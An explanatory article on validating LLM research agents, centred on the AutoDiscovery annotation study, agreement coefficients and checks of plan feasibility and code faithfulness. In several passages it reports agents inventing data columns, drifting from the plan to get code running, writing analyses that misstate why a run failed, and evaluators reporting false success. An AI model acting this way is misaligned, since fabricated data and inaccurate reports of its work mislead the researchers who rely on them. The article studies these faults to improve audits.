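# Validating LLM research agents: expert annotation of experiment plans, code and duplicate hypotheses, and how to measure annotator agreement

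## What a research agent produces and what an audit checks

A research agent is software that uses a large language model, a neural network that generates text and code, to carry out the steps of a scientific study. It proposes hypotheses, plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results. The agents discussed here work entirely by computation. They analyse existing datasets or run machine-learning experiments, and a person may not see the results until the end.

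Research agents can also produce a lot of output. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) hosts AutoDiscovery, an agent that can test up to 500 hypotheses in one run. By late May 2026, its users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026). Nobody reads that many analyses as closely as a referee reads a paper, so audits rely on a sample of the agent's artifacts, and annotators label each one as sound or unsound. An artifact is anything the agent produces that an annotator can inspect, such as a hypothesis, plan, program, log or finished paper.

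### From one hypothesis to the next

*Data-driven Discovery with Large Generative Models* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype in which the language model GPT-4 acts as planner, programmer, interpreter of results and critic. Later agents mostly refine this division of labour.

A cycle starts from a hypothesis, which *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) defines as a statement of relationships between variables in some context. The experiment plan then describes, in ordinary language, the analysis that will test the hypothesis. (AutoDiscovery writes the plan first, then a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.) A programming agent turns the plan into code. An ordinary program with no language model runs the code and returns the printed output and whether the run succeeded. If the code crashes, the error goes back to the programming agent for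 another try, up to six tries in AutoDiscovery. Once the code runs, another agent writes an analysis, a short explanation of the results, which the system uses when choosing the next hypothesis.

A research agent saves files at each step. For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a pipeline of six agents that worked from a shared folder. The folder held an idea note, a set of hypotheses, a plan, code for each hypothesis, the output of that code, session logs and a paper outline.

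Some newer systems require a stricter record. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent that has the idea from the agent that tests it. The ideation agent may read earlier results but may not run anything. It must hand over a structured record with a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and the checks that the work must pass. The system rejects a record with missing fields, and the execution agent starts only after a complete one is handed over. An auditor can then compare the code with a plan that was written before the experiment.

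An auditor who sees only the final paper can easily miss faults in a research agent's work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source research agents for four kinds of fault, including data leakage (test data slipping into training) and selecting favourable results after the fact. Such faults were far easier to detect with access to the logs and code than from the paper alone.

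### A hypothesis about savings and body weight

To illustrate the possible faults, suppose an agent receives a survey of 2,000 adults with five columns: age, income, gender, body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and saving behaviour. The last column records whether the respondent added to savings over the past year, left them unchanged, or withdrew more than they put in.

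In *Are Time Preference and Body Mass Index Associated*, Smith, Bogin and Bishai (2005) used real data of this kind, from a long-running American survey, to study whether people who put more weight on the present than on the future are heavier. They found some evidence of this among Black and Hispanic men and Black women. They used saving behaviour as a proxy for time preference, and Majumder and colleagues point out that an agent repeating the study has to distinguish two similar columns. One marks people who withdrew more than they saved, and the other marks people whose savings did not change or who had none. Code that confused the two columns would still run without an error message.

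The agent's hypothesis is that people who spent down their savings have a higher body mass index than people who did not, after adjusting for income. A sound plan would fit the regression

BMI = b₀ + b₁ × spent_down + b₂ × income + error,

where spent_down is 1 for people who withdrew more than they saved and 0 for everyone else. The number of interest is b₁, the expected difference in body mass index between two people with the same income, only one of whom spent down savings. The hypothesis predicts that b₁ is positive.

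Suppose the agent writes a more ambitious plan to compare the daily calorie intake of the two groups and see whether diet explains the difference in weight. The idea is reasonable, but the survey has no diet column, so nobody can run the plan. Ideally, the code stops at the missing column. It is worse if the programming agent makes up the values, because then the run finishes and produces a result. Agarwal and colleagues report that the models in their own system occasionally introduce attributes that the dataset does not contain, and that instructions in the prompt do not fully prevent this.

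A different fault occurs when the plan is sound but the code leaves out the income term. Suppose half of the 2,000 respondents have low incomes and an average body mass index of 29, and the other half have high incomes and an average of 26. Suppose also that 400 people in the low-income half and 100 in the high-income half spent down their savings, and that spending down makes no difference to weight within either half. The correct regression then gives a b₁ of about zero. Without income, the program compares the 500 people who spent down with the other 1,500. The first group's average is (400 × 29 + 100 × 26) / 500 = 28.4, and the second's is (600 × 29 + 900 × 26) / 1,500 = 27.2, so the program reports a gap of 1.2 points. If body mass index has a standard deviation of five points within each half, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 samples. The program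 raises no error, and the output looks like a strong finding.

Forty hypotheses later, the agent restates the original claim in other words, proposing that, with income held constant, body mass index is higher among respondents who withdrew more from savings than they deposited.

### Three questions for the auditor

These faults correspond to three criteria. Experiment validity means that the available data suffice to carry out the plan and that the result would bear on the hypothesis. Implementation faithfulness means that the code carries out the plan without a deviation that changes what is tested. Duplication means that a hypothesis makes the same claim as another, under a stated definition of sameness.

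The answers vary independently, as four versions of the savings study show:

| Plan | Code | Valid plan? | Faithful code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regress body mass index on spending down and income | Does exactly that | Yes | Yes |
| Regress body mass index on spending down and income | Omits income | Yes | No |
| Correlate income with saving behaviour | Does exactly that | No | Yes |
| Compare the calorie intake of the two groups | Invents a calorie column, then compares | No | No |

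All four programs finish without an error message, so counting successful runs does not distinguish them. The correlation of income with saving behaviour is the easiest to overlook because the code is correct and the data exist, but the result has no bearing on body mass index. Duplication can occur in any row of the table, and even a perfectly executed study may repeat an earlier one.

Research agents sometimes write code that is unfaithful to the plan. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, the plan combined a learned simulation of an environment with a tree-search planner. Training ran into computing limits after one percent of its steps, and the coding agent rewrote the script around a simpler, standard reinforcement-learning method. They call this implementation drift. To get something working, the agent simplifies the code until it only superficially resembles the proposal. A loop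 that returns crashed code for repair and accepts code that runs plausibly encourages this drift. Lange and colleagues guard against one version of the problem by separating two decisions. A program becomes the new best candidate if it is correct and scores higher, but the planned work counts as complete only if every check passes.

Each question also has borderline cases. If the plan names income and the code uses its logarithm, most statisticians would accept the change, but an annotator needs a rule about which deviations matter.

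Whether two hypotheses count as duplicates depends even more on the definition. AutoDiscovery's instructions for comparing two hypotheses require the same context, the same variables and an equivalent statistical relationship, so the savings claim restricted to women would count as new. On a natural reading, so would the claim that people who spend down savings are lighter. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of datasets with planted hypotheses, treats claims that differ only in direction or size as the same hypothesis and uses the difference only to judge whether a claim is right. Under that rule, an agent that proposed both "heavier" and "lighter" would have found one hypothesis, because both claims concern the same mechanism.

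The three questions don't cover whether the hypothesis is true. An experiment with a valid plan and faithful code is successful even if it refutes the hypothesis. It may also support a hypothesis that is false as a causal claim, because survey data show associations. The benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* can test causal claims directly, because its evaluator has access to the hidden model that generated the data and can change one variable at a time. Fewer than half of the best agent's distinct hypotheses passed this test, which required the effect size to be correct within 10 percent.

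### Annotators who agree and annotators who are right

The people who answer these questions in an audit also make mistakes, so two annotators usually label the same items independently. Observed agreement is the share of items they label the same way. If they label 100 programs as faithful or unfaithful and match on 92, observed agreement is 92 percent.

That number measures reliability, the consistency of the labelling. Validity, in the sense used for labels, means that the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics, treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity: where two annotators contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The reverse inference fails. Artstein (2012) illustrates this in lecture slides with a thermometer, which can be reliable and still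 badly calibrated. (Experiment validity is a property of the plan; annotators can agree about it completely and be mistaken.)

Suppose two annotators check the program that omitted income, but see only the plan and the agent's own analysis. The plan specifies an adjustment for income, and the agent writes in its analysis that, after this adjustment, people who spent down their savings score 1.2 points higher. Both annotators mark the code as faithful, so they agree perfectly but are wrong. A third annotator with the same materials would probably make the same mistake. To find the fault, someone has to open the code or run the correct regression. Trehan and Chopra had the same problem with an automated evaluator, which reported success despite obvious failures. They traced this to its reliance on report files written during the experiment instead of the raw logs.

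Agreement can also be high simply because most items belong to one category. If 98 of 100 programs are faithful, an annotator who marks them all as faithful without looking will agree with an error-free annotator on 98. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are meant to correct for agreement expected by chance, but they estimate it differently.

### Why small error rates matter in bulk

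A wrong regression in a single paper is ordinary in science, but a research agent can produce many. If one program in fifty tested something other than the stated claim, a run of 500 hypotheses would contain ten such errors, and 46,000 hypotheses would contain 920.

The loop then carries the errors forward. Once the agent has recorded that spending down savings goes with higher weight at any given income, its natural next hypotheses are that the link is stronger among women or that it fades with age, and both assume the false finding is true. In Lange and colleagues' system, parallel workers read one another's conclusions at the start of every cycle, so one worker's mistake could reach the rest, although rubric checks and an optional periodic clearing of the shared memory work against this. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues similarly that in science as a whole, the output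 of one stage becomes the input of the next, and machine-written claims may enter the literature before anyone has checked them. Chauhan illustrates the compounding with a distortion factor of 2.18, which is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) rather than a measurement.

Statistical corrections address a different source of error, which is chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) points out that if an agent tests 2,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5 percent level, about 100 will pass by chance. In Sargsyan's simulation, false findings reached 41 percent of all reported findings under a fixed threshold, but stayed near 1 percent under a procedure that spreads the permitted error over the whole sequence of tests. Such a procedure would very likely not stop the savings result, because the 1.2-point gap is a real difference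 between the groups, which income explains.

Duplicates inflate the number of discoveries. If an agent reports 20 discoveries and six of them are versions of the savings claim, it has made 15. A reader who does not notice may also mistake the six for replications, which is worse than getting the total wrong. All six come from the same 2,000 respondents, and if every program omitted income, they all repeat the same mistake. Duplicates arise because an agent tends to find a strong effect in a dataset repeatedly. The agent in *Searching for What Matters* subtracts what its accepted hypotheses already explain before it looks for the next one, and when the researchers switched that step off, duplicates rose by 68.8 percent.

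## Expert annotation of a sample: the AutoDiscovery study

Agarwal and colleagues had human annotators check AutoDiscovery's experiment plans, code and duplicate hypotheses. The annotators judged about 98 percent of the sampled plans valid and about 98 percent of the programs faithful, and they accepted about 91 percent of the hypothesis pairs that the agent had grouped as duplicates. How far to trust these high rates depends on details of the study design, most of which are in the appendix.

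### How AutoDiscovery works through a hypothesis

AutoDiscovery organizes its work as a tree in which each node holds one hypothesis with its plan, code and analysis. A new node builds on the experiments above it in the same branch. Each run in the published experiments had a budget of 500 hypotheses.

Within a node, a language model plays several roles under different instructions. Once the programmer's code has run, or its six attempts have failed, a reviewer compares the code, the output and the analyst's report with the plan. If the reviewer reports a problem, a reviser rewrites the plan and the programmer starts again, but this happens only once per hypothesis. After the second review, the agent moves on to a new experiment even if the reviewer still reports a problem.

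The agent decides where to grow the tree by measuring surprise. It asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, then asks n more times after showing it the results. With k₁ "true" answers before and k₂ after, the estimated beliefs are

before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n).

A result counts as surprising if the two estimates lie on opposite sides of 0.5. With GPT-4o, n was 30. If the model answers "true" 24 of 30 times before the experiment and 3 of 30 times after it, the estimate falls from 25/32 = 0.78 to 28/62 = 0.45, so the result is surprising. The search then favours branches that have produced surprises, but also gives some weight to branches it has rarely visited.

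### The sample and the questions

For the questions about plans and code, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 175 nodes from a single run and gave them to two annotators. The run explored nls_bmi, a dataset of survey data on saving, income and body mass index, similar to the data in the savings example. The dataset comes from DiscoveryBench, a collection of discovery tasks drawn from published papers.

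For duplicates, the AutoDiscovery study drew 120 pairs of hypotheses from runs on five DiscoveryBench datasets, and one to three annotators judged each pair. Both hypotheses in a pair came from the same cluster, so the sample can reveal false merges but not duplicates that the agent missed.

The annotators answered fixed questions in an internal tool. They could answer Yes, No or Unsure to "Is the experiment valid?" and "Was the experiment faithfully implemented?" To identify duplicates, they compared a target hypothesis with a list of others and marked each one Duplicate, Not a duplicate or Unsure. A duplicate was a hypothesis with exactly or nearly the same meaning as the target.

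The validity question combines two conditions, so in the savings example the plan that needs a calorie column and the plan that correlates income with saving would both get a No, but for different reasons. The published percentages don't separate the two reasons. Agarwal and colleagues also give no rule for borderline deviations from the plan.

| Artifact | Sample | Annotators | Judged sound | Agreement (AC1) |
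|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment plan | 175 nodes, one dataset | 2 | 98.58% | 0.97 |
| Implementation | 175 nodes, one dataset | 2 | 98.01% | 0.98 |
| Duplicate pairs | 120 pairs, five datasets | 1 to 3 | 90.76% | 0.75 |

AC1 is Gwet's chance-corrected coefficient, on which 1 means full agreement.

The published figures, 98.58 percent for valid plans and 98.01 percent for faithful code, do not correspond to whole numbers of nodes out of 175. For example, 172 valid plans would give 98.29 percent, and 173 would give 98.86. The figures probably come from pooling individual answers, roughly two per node. A pool of 352 fits both, with five answers other than Yes for the plans and seven for the code. (A pool of 351 fits as well.) But the figures would also fit if the annotators settled on one label per node and Agarwal and colleagues dropped the nodes marked Unsure. The counts could then be 139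 valid plans out of 141 and 148 faithful programs out of 151, with 34 plans and 24 programs left out of the calculation. Counting those as failures would lower the figures to 79 percent for plans and 85 percent for code.

Agarwal and colleagues do not explain how they treated Unsure answers or combined the labels of two annotators who disagreed. The duplicate figure has a similar oddity, since 90.76 percent matches 108 of 119 pairs but no whole number out of 120. The individual labels would settle these questions, but the front page of their released code repository does not mention any annotation data.

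### What the annotators saw

The annotators were authors of the paper. The appendix uses the term "author annotator" for the people who worked in the internal tool. Authors are well suited to the job because they know how the agent phrases its plans and which columns the dataset has, and they can read statistical code. But they have an interest in the result, and colleagues who built a system together probably share a sense of what counts as a minor deviation. High agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between two strangers, who would have to take their standard from written instructions.

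The paper's main text and appendix differ on what material the annotators received. According to the main text, the nodes came with "associated experiments, code, and analysis". According to the appendix, each annotator answered the questions based on the experiment plan, the experiment analysis and a review summary, with no code listed.

Whether the annotators had the code hardly matters for experiment validity, because they can judge a plan from the plan itself and a description of the dataset. It may matter a great deal for implementation faithfulness. If they worked without the code, they were in the same position as the two imagined annotators who passed the program without income. Even if they had the code, the study does not record how often they opened it.

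The review summary is also a problem because it comes from the agent's own reviewer, which was instructed to "assess whether the experiment was faithfully implemented". The annotators therefore read an answer to their second question before giving their own. Two people who read the same favourable summary may overlook the same fault, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. It would be better to hide the summary until both annotators had answered.

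One of the failed runs in the appendix shows how far an analysis can drift from its program. The program, written for the nls_bmi data, was supposed to measure how much each variable contributes to differences in body mass index. Its list of predictors includes body mass index itself, in standardised form. A model that predicts a variable from itself will attribute nearly everything to that variable, so the result would have been worthless. (The appendix does not print the plan, so the mistake may have started there.)

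The run timed out before it produced a result, and the only recorded output was the word "Timeout". The analyst role reported that time ran out during the final stage, the repeated refitting that estimates uncertainty, but nothing in the output supports this. The code makes it unlikely, because an earlier sampling step needs a range for each of seven predictors and receives only four, which would probably have stopped the program first. The analysis recommends smaller samples and fewer repetitions but does not mention the circular predictor. Someone who read only this analysis would conclude that the experiment was well designed and only took too long to run.

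### Which nodes reached the annotators

The annotators also saw each node only after the programmer had had up to six attempts at the code and the reviewer had had a chance to order a revision. The 98 percent figure therefore describes the whole loop. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know how reliable the finished output is, since users receive the output after review. It does not show how often the programmer gets the code right without a reviewer, or what share of faults the reviewer catches.

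The reviewer and the programmer are the same underlying model, so the errors that remain after review are disproportionately ones that the model fails to detect. Its summary will describe the faulty work as faithful, so an annotator most needs the code in these cases.

Some nodes never produce a usable result. The failures that Agarwal and colleagues list include time-outs, a log message that repeated more than 66,000 times, a lost network connection, and requests that the model provider rejected, apparently because the dataset involved race or gender. The nls_bmi data have columns for both. Agarwal and colleagues do not state whether such nodes could enter the sample, or how the annotators labelled them if they did. If 20 of 200 nodes fail to run and 176 of the other 180 have faithful code, the share with faithful code is 98 percent when the failures are left out and 88 percent when they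 are counted as unfaithful.

An annotator might reasonably label a timed-out program Yes, because the code followed the plan, or No, because the experiment did not finish. An audit can avoid this ambiguity by reporting failed runs as a separate category.

The search for surprise creates a different gap between the sample and what people read. A coding mistake can produce an unexpected result, and the search rewards unexpected results. Suppose that 2 percent of programs are unfaithful, that faithful programs surprise the model 20 percent of the time, and that unfaithful ones do so 60 percent of the time. Among the surprising results, the share of unfaithful programs is then

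(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 5.8 percent,

almost three times the overall rate. The 20 and 60 percent are invented, but the direction is plausible, because a broken analysis has less reason to match what the model already believes. Agarwal and colleagues do not break down validity by surprise. A reader of AutoDiscovery's output would want that breakdown, since the hosted version ranks its results by surprise.

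### One dataset out of twenty-one

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery's search on 21 datasets, covering subjects from fish evolution to mortgages and brain tissue, but the figures for plans and code come only from nls_bmi. That dataset is probably one of the easier ones. The timed-out program reads a single preprocessed file and uses eight columns, most of them familiar measures such as age and income. A planner has fewer chances to misread such a table than to misread pathology scores from donated brains.

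The 175 nodes also come from one tree, in which each experiment takes its context from its ancestors. If the agent misreads a column early in a branch, later experiments in that branch may repeat the mistake, and a correct reading may likewise carry over. The 175 related nodes therefore provide less information than 175 unrelated experiments would. Annotating twenty nodes from each of nine datasets would have taken about the same effort and would have shown whether validity varies between datasets.

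Some evidence suggests that output quality varies a lot between datasets. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) describes a University of Washington course in which ten student teams tried the hosted AutoDiscovery on data they chose. One team gave it 24,000 simulated configurations of a nuclear reactor and found roughly half of the hypotheses illogical and none worth pursuing. On measurements from real reactor-physics experiments, the agent produced about 15 leads that seemed worth a closer look. The team attributed the poor results on simulated data to the way the agent gauges surprise, which relies on expectations about real measurements.

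The students' estimate does not contradict the 98 percent figure, because "illogical" is their own category and an illogical hypothesis can still have a valid plan and code that follows it faithfully. But the estimate is a reason to doubt that a figure from one clean survey dataset applies to whatever data a user uploads.

### Outside raters for surprise and interest

The same paper contains a second human study, with a very different design, which tested whether results that surprise the model also surprise people. Agarwal and colleagues hired participants through Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies, and paid them $16.68 an hour. Participants needed a master's degree or PhD in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences, and had to speak fluent English and live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

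Three people independently completed each survey, which covered one dataset and 20 hypotheses. They first rated their familiarity with the dataset and its domain. Then, for each hypothesis, they moved four sliders between 0 (false) and 1 (true), with 0.5 for unsure. The sliders recorded whether they believed the hypothesis, whether knowing the answer would be useful to them, whether it would be useful to science, and whether the hypothesis was interesting. The median participant took 20 minutes, or about a minute per hypothesis.

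The paper reports 1,620 hypotheses in one place and more than 500 in another. Majumder and Agarwal (2025) also report more than 500 in *AutoDS*, their announcement of the system. The two numbers would be consistent if 1,620 were the number of ratings, with three for each of 540 hypotheses.

The hypotheses came from four versions of the agent, each with a different reward for its search. When the search rewarded the belief shift described above, 67 percent of the discoveries surprised the human raters. The other versions used the model's direct judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and 11, 15 and 21 percent of their discoveries, respectively, surprised the raters. The 67 percent figure doesn't match the averages for raters with low, medium and high familiarity, which are 64, 66 and 62 percent, because an overall average cannot exceed all three. Either it was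 calculated differently or one of the numbers is wrong. In both cases, the gap between the belief-shift version and the others is still large.

Agreement among the outside raters was 0.61 for low familiarity with the subject, 0.51 for medium and 0.71 for high. These figures are much lower than the authors' 0.97 and 0.98, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the outsiders worked in threes and used sliders, and Agarwal and colleagues do not name the coefficient for this study. Agreement also does not rise steadily with familiarity, so we can't attribute the disagreement simply to ignorance of the subject.

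Interest and usefulness were poor measures for comparing the four versions. Average ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness, whichever reward guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both notions are too subjective to steer an agent.

### Why the two studies need different people

Whether a program includes an income term is a factual question, so if two annotators disagree, a third person can settle it by reading the code. Annotators need the skill and time to read the code and preferably no stake in the answer, and adding more of them helps only if they make different mistakes.

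Surprise depends on the rater's own expectations. An economist may expect people who spend down their savings to be heavier while an engineer does not, and both labels are correct. Adjudicating their disagreement would destroy the information the study was meant to collect. The raters need to resemble the people whose reactions are of interest, and there need to be enough of them to average over their differences. Authors would be poor raters because they have seen the agent's results and know what they hope to find.

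By this standard, the study chose its raters reasonably well. However, the abstract calls them domain experts, although the screening required only a broad technical degree, not knowledge of the dataset's field. A chemist rating hypotheses about savings and body weight, for example, would be an educated outsider.

The artifact audit needed independent analysts who read code for a living, and neither study used any. They would have cost far more than the Prolific raters. Judgements in the outside study cost about 28 cents each, and checking a regression program against its plan takes more than a minute. For most research groups, the realistic compromise is probably to let authors label the full sample and pay an outsider to label part of it, showing the outsider the code but not the reviewer's summary.

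High surprise ratings cannot make up for weaknesses in the audit. The survey had no slider for surprise, so Agarwal and colleagues presumably derived it by comparing a rater's belief with the agent's result. If so, suppose a rater correctly doubts that people who spend down their savings weigh more than others with the same income. That rater would count as surprised when the faulty program reports a gap of 1.2 points. Errors in the code can therefore raise the human surprise rate just as they raise the model's.

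### The models and the later versions

Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o for their main experiments and repeated them with o4-mini, which reasons for longer before it answers. They do not specify which model produced the audited nodes, but it was probably GPT-4o, since the audit appears among the main results. With o4-mini the agent found somewhat more surprises and proposed more complex hypotheses. One predicted that fish in neighbouring South American river basins evolve at similar rates. To test it, a program has to define which basins are neighbours and correct for their arrangement in space, and it could depart from the plan at either step. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so the audit does not show whether o4-mini would make more errors than GPT-4o or fewer. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025, so the error rates of either are weak evidence about current models.

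The agent has also changed, according to a changelog that Agarwal and colleagues added to the paper in February 2026. The model now states its belief on a five-step scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true" and may decline to comment. The search rewards the size of the change in belief and no longer requires it to cross a threshold. The old selection rule produced wide, shallow trees with simpler hypotheses, so the researchers replaced it with one that produces deeper trees. The agent also runs several experiments in parallel, which let it complete 500 in about the time 100 used to take.

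The changelog lists no new audit of plans, code or duplicates. It also lists no changes to the programmer or the reviewer, so their error rate on a given hypothesis may well be the same as before. But the agent now proposes different hypotheses from those in the audited tree, which came from the older search and were simpler. Deeper nodes also carry a longer history in their prompts, and Agarwal and colleagues report that in the original system, nodes with more than about 150 ancestors can overflow the model's context and behave erratically.

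*StatefulDiscovery* (2026) uses an adapted version of AutoDiscovery as one of four baselines in a comparison of agents on 40 open-ended tasks. In August 2026 Ai2 reported that cancer researchers had confirmed one of AutoDiscovery's findings, an unexpectedly strong immune signature in invasive lobular breast cancer, in an independent patient dataset and in laboratory analysis of tumour samples. This supports a single claim much more strongly than any annotator's Yes. But the researchers chose the finding because it looked promising, so its confirmation can't be used to estimate how many of the agent's other experiments are sound. According to Ai2's launch announcement, the hosted version shows the hypothesis, statistical analysis and Python code in a panel beside each result, so users can inspect the experiments themselves.

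## Whether a planned experiment can be run with the available data

AutoDiscovery's annotators judged 98.58 percent of its plans valid, but they had a single question, "Is the experiment valid?", for everything that can go wrong between a hypothesis and its test. Six narrower questions cover most of those faults, and an annotator can take them in order:

1. Does the dataset contain the variables in the plan, or can a program derive them from it?
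2. Do those variables measure the concepts in the hypothesis?
3. Does each group in the comparison have enough cases?
4. Does the design suit the claim, for example if the claim is causal?
5. Do the available computing power and time suffice?
6. Would either outcome change a reasonable person's belief in the hypothesis?

### The checks applied to the savings survey

The invented survey of 2,000 adults has columns for age, income, gender, body mass index and saving behaviour. A plan about obesity passes the first check even though there is no obesity column, because the program can mark everyone with a body mass index of 30 or more as obese. A plan about savings as a share of income fails because the saving column shows only whether savings grew, shrank or stayed level.

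Plans from AutoDiscovery often need this check. Agarwal and colleagues instructed the agent not to use columns that it cannot derive from the data, but they also encouraged it to build composite variables. The agent sometimes breaks this rule, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that without human oversight, invented columns may lead to spurious findings. An annotator therefore needs a list of the columns with their definitions, and a formula for each composite variable.

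Whether a variable measures the right concept depends on the wording of the hypothesis. If the claim is that people who spent down their savings are heavier, the saving column records that behaviour directly. If the agent rephrases the claim as "impatient people are heavier", the same column becomes a proxy for impatience. People also draw on savings because they have lost a job or retired, so the annotator has to decide whether the proxy is good enough.

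Agarwal and colleagues also encourage the agent to study subsets of the data, and a subset can shrink quickly. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 high-income respondents spent down their savings. If half of all high-income respondents are women and a fifth of those women are over 60, a plan limited to high-income women over 60 compares 10 people who spent down with 90 who did not. With a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of the difference is

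5 × √(1/10 + 1/90) = 1.67 points.

If the true difference is one point, a test at the usual 5 percent level will detect it about 9 percent of the time. The regression on all 2,000 respondents has a standard error of about 0.28 points and will detect the same difference about 95 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues wrote a search program without a language model to compare with their agent. The program skips any subgroup that makes up too small a share of the data, but their instructions to the agent set no such minimum.

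A causal claim is harder to check because the code will still run. The survey measures each person once, so it cannot show whether spending down savings leads to weight gain. Heavier people may have higher medical bills, or losing a job may affect both savings and weight. Adjusting for income only partly addresses these alternatives. AutoDiscovery's instructions list "causally mediating" among the relationships that a hypothesis may propose, so annotators should expect such claims. They can often fix the plan by rewording the claim as an association.

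*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a misleading association. In the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" is associated with whichever party holds the majority. Earlier systems had proposed that it marks a speaker as a Republican, but that link reverses in other sessions. Causal claims usually need an intervention, which an agent that has only a finished survey cannot make. To test hypotheses about what makes people fill in a sign-up form, Sengupta and colleagues ran an A/B test, a live experiment that compares different versions, with a large consumer brand and found an effect of +344 percent.

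Computing time is rarely a problem with 2,000 rows, but a plan that refits a model 10,000 times to estimate uncertainty can exceed AutoDiscovery's ten-minute limit. If each fit takes a tenth of a second, the program needs about 17 minutes. With 2,000 refits it would finish in under four minutes, and the estimate would usually be good enough.

The last check is how much people would learn from the result. Suppose an annotator considers a one-point difference and no difference equally likely. With the regression on all respondents, a significant result raises the probability of a difference from 50 to 95 percent, and a non-significant one lowers it to 5 percent. With the 100 high-income women over 60, a significant result raises it to 65 percent and a non-significant one lowers it to 49 percent, so the annotator would learn almost nothing from a non-significant result.

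According to Agarwal and colleagues, a valid experiment is one that the agent can implement with the available data and that "helps to confirm the hypothesis". Taken literally, this definition allows plans that can confirm a hypothesis too easily. If a plan splits the survey into 20 separate subgroups and counts the hypothesis as supported when any one of them shows a significant difference, it will support a false hypothesis 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The instructions to AutoDiscovery's own reviewer are better because they call for results that people can interpret whether they support or reject the hypothesis.

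### Reading the plan and attempting the run

Reading a plan takes minutes, and it is the only way to judge relevance, because a program can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Trying to run the experiment gives much stronger evidence about feasibility than reading the plan, though a run may fail because the programmer made a mistake or succeed because they changed the plan.

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) has figures that illustrate both problems. The paper describes a research agent, also called CodeScientist, that proposes and runs experiments on language-model agents in simulated environments. In pilot studies, nearly all of its ideas were too complex or too open-ended for its programming component, so the researchers gave the idea generator summaries of working code samples. The improved version produced about 2,000 ideas. From a sample of these,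 an expert picked 50 that looked viable and added brief comments, and the system attempted each one five times.

| Outcome | Share of 250 attempts |
|---|---|
| Completed | 41% |
| Reached the limit of 25 debugging rounds | 32% |
| Reached the limit of six hours | 18% |
| Code generation failed, for example because the code was too long | 9% |

The average attempt cost $4.23 and took a little over two hours. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the completion rate does not describe current agents.

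An attempt that used up its debugging rounds may have failed because the plan was impossible or because the model programmed it badly, so the 59 percent failure rate does not show how many plans were infeasible. The model could write only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and a program that was too long for it might have been easy for a person. Repeated attempts help to separate the two causes. If every failure were due to the plan, all five attempts at an idea would succeed or fail together, and about 41 percent of the ideas would be feasible. If attempts failed independently, 1 − 0.59⁵ = 93 percent of the ideas would have at least one completed run. The published totals count attempts, so they are consistent with both cases. An audit that makes several attempts should therefore report whether any of them succeeded for each plan. Someone should also read the error messages to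 distinguish problems with the plan, such as a missing data column, from coding mistakes, such as a misspelled function name.

Completed runs need checking too, partly because the agent itself decided when an experiment was complete. In one case, the benchmark the experiment called for was not available, so the agent made its own by taking random actions in an environment it could reach. This may have been a sensible repair, but the original plan was not feasible, and a count of completed runs does not show that. An expert reviewing the finished discoveries found another case, in which the agent being tested built a graph of its surroundings, then ignored it and acted at random.

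### Researchers who carried out machine-written ideas

A skilled person is less likely than a 2024 model to fail at the programming, so human attempts are better evidence about the plans themselves. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas and human experts wrote 19, and all 43 proposed new ways to prompt language models. The researchers did not know who had written their idea, and they worked on it for 103 hours on average. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they had to record every change.

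The machine-written ideas needed 3.1 changes on average and the human ones 2.9, but the kinds of change differed. The 24 machine-written ideas needed 18 changes of dataset and 13 of metric, while the 19 human ideas needed 11 of dataset and 5 of metric. The human ideas more often left out prompt details. The samples are small, but they suggest that the machine-written plans were weaker in their choice of datasets and metrics, which the first two checks cover.

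In six of the machine-written ideas and none of the human-written ones, researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. In one of the six, native speakers and cultural experts were to rate a model's answers in different languages. Reviewers of the proposal liked this part. To make the plan feasible, the researcher used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project objected that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

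Si and colleagues stopped and excluded only one project because of the idea itself, which was so vague that the participant had to invent the details of the method. Another 22 participants dropped out for personal reasons. Of the 44 ideas that got a fair trial, 43 were feasible in the sense that a competent researcher could make the plan work with some changes. The share that worked exactly as written was probably much lower, since the average idea needed about three changes. Auditors therefore have to specify which meaning of "feasible" they are using.

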